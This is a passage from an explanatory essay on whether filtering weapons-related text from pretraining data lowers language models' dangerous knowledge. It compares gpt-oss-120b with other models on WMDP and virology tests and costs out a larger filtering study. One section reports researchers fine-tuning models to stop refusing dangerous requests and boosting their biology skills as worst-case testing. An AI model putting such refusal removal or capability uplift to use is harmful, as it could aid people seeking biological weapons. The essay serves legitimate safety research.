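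The proposal doesn't answer Wei's point about tools, because the general version could still look things up. It also creates a second set of weights that would be more valuable to a thief than the first, and it works only for companies that control access to their models. O'Brien notes that these companies can debate the trade-off because they have other safeguards, which users could remove from an open-weight model.

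### A filtered open-weight model that knows its biology

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports two changes to the pretraining data for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

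Wallace and colleagues tested the second change by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model that performs about as well on general tests but for which OpenAI had not cut the biology data in this way. They trained both models to stop refusing dangerous requests, so that refusals would not lower the scores. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but gpt-oss scored about as well as its general ability would predict. They conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". This is probably the negative OpenAI result that O'Brien has said is hard to reconcile with his own.

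The conflict is smaller than it seems. The comparison concerns halving the biology data, and Wallace and colleagues do not say whether o4-mini had the same weapons filter. The experiment with missing labels suggested that deleting half of the text on a subject has well under half the effect of deleting all of it, so we should expect halving to have little effect at any model size.

Wallace and colleagues also infer, more hopefully, that if less biology text made so little difference, an attacker may gain little by training gpt-oss on more of it. They tried to raise the model's biological abilities with web browsing, specialist data and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The resulting model slightly outperformed OpenAI's o3 on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests, it performed about as well as o3 on average.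 These results indicate how capable the model can become, but they don't isolate the filter's effect, because an unfiltered version might have gained more or less from the same treatment.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a Meta model with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and two other open-weight models. The table gives accuracy in percent. The 95% margins of error are about 2 points for WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, 4 to 5 for its chemistry questions, and 6 to 9 for the other tests.

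| Test | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 86.3 | 86.4 | 83.2 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 73.3 | 76.5 | 65.9 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 61.4 | 70.5 | 69.0 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 47.4 | 41.8 | 38.5 |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | 48.1 | 39.4 | 33.2 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions | 40.7 | 27.3 | 25.7 |

gpt-oss, which had filtered training data, thus matched Llama 4 Maverick on WMDP's biology questions and beat it on practical virology by more than chance would easily explain. This is weak evidence that the filter achieved little, because the models differ in much more than their filters. Different companies built them from different data. Meta ran gpt-oss at its highest reasoning effort, so it could work through a question at length before answering, while Maverick has no such setting. The comparison models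 may also have had filtered data. Rathi and Radford cite Meta's report on its earlier Llama 3 as an example of basic safety filtering at large developers.

Such comparisons reveal little about filters. Of the three models, gpt-oss did worst on cybersecurity, the WMDP subject that its weapons filters don't target, and tied for first on biology, which they do target. Taken at face value, these results would mean that filtering improves a model's knowledge of a subject, which is implausible.

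We can still put a limit on the filter's effect without an unfiltered counterpart, because no model can score above 100%. With chance at 25%, the largest possible reduction in the margin over chance is:

(100 − 86.3) / (100 − 25) ≈ 18%

OpenAI's filter had a smaller relative effect on this test than the filter in Anthropic's small experiment (33%) or the Strong Filter in *Deep Ignorance* (46%). This limit applies only to the score, part of which may come from reasoning, cues in the answer options or WMDP questions that leaked into the training data. A near-perfect score on common facts could also hide the loss of rare ones. Still, *The WMDP Benchmark* argues that a model with a low score is unlikely to be dangerous, and gpt-oss scores too high for that argument to apply.

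We can't tell from this result whether a stricter filter would fail at this size. OpenAI hasn't published how much text its filter removed or how many dangerous documents it missed. A researcher interviewed for Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) attributes this kind of secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

### Does discarded text become more valuable?

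Larger models might also lose more performance when a filter deletes harmless text. Mohri and colleagues studied this for quality filters, which remove repetitive, garbled or badly written pages. They took random samples from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered versions. They trained each model for many passes over its data to find the best performance that a dataset allows without a compute limit.

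One study tested five filters on a sample of 670 million tokens, keeping between 2% and 50% of the text. With little compute, training on the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. With enough compute, models of 330 million parameters or more did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. The smallest model probably would never have done so, however long it trained.

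The crossover came later for larger samples. Before unfiltered data beat RefinedWeb, a standard set of filters, a model with 1 billion parameters had to go through the 670-million-token sample about once and a 10-billion-token sample about ten times. Extending the trend to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project a crossover at around 10³⁰ operations, 2,000 times their figure for today's largest runs. This projection is very rough because it extrapolates across a 24,000-fold increase in the amount of text.

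Discarding text therefore seems to hurt general performance more as compute grows, at least once a developer has used up the available text and has to repeat it. But the quality filters removed at least half of the data, while the weapons filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed less than a tenth. A weapons filter should do little harm to general performance as long as fresh text is available to replace what it deletes. Fresh text on general subjects can't make up for deleted text on immunology, however, and Mohri and colleagues measured only average performance on broad collections of text.

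In another experiment, Mohri and colleagues added web documents whose words they had shuffled into random order. These documents made the smallest model worse, but a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with them than without. The exception was the largest dose, where training stopped before the model caught up. They suggest that a large model can learn from which words occur together. For example, even a scrambled sentence about France and Paris is some evidence that the two are connected. If large models can learn from such poor material, they may also learn more from the traces of a dangerous subject that a filter leaves behind. This would support Rathi and Radford's fear of a reversal, but nobody has tested it with a filtered subject.

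### The missing pair of large models

No published study seems to compare language models above 7 billion parameters that differ only in a hazard filter. O'Brien says EleutherAI and Geodesic Research, another research group, have wanted to study how filtering scales but lacked the compute. He hoped they could do so in 2026.

We can estimate the price from his earlier models. Each took 128 processors about five days, or roughly $77,000 at $5 per processor-hour. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, needs about 26 times as much compute:

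(6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion) / (6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion) ≈ 26

One run would therefore cost about $2 million, and a filtered and unfiltered pair about $4 million. That is a lot for an academic group but little for a company that trains frontier models. Researchers would learn the most from the pair by testing both models with and without search tools, since Wei's and O'Brien's expectations differ most on whether a filter still matters once a model can look things up.
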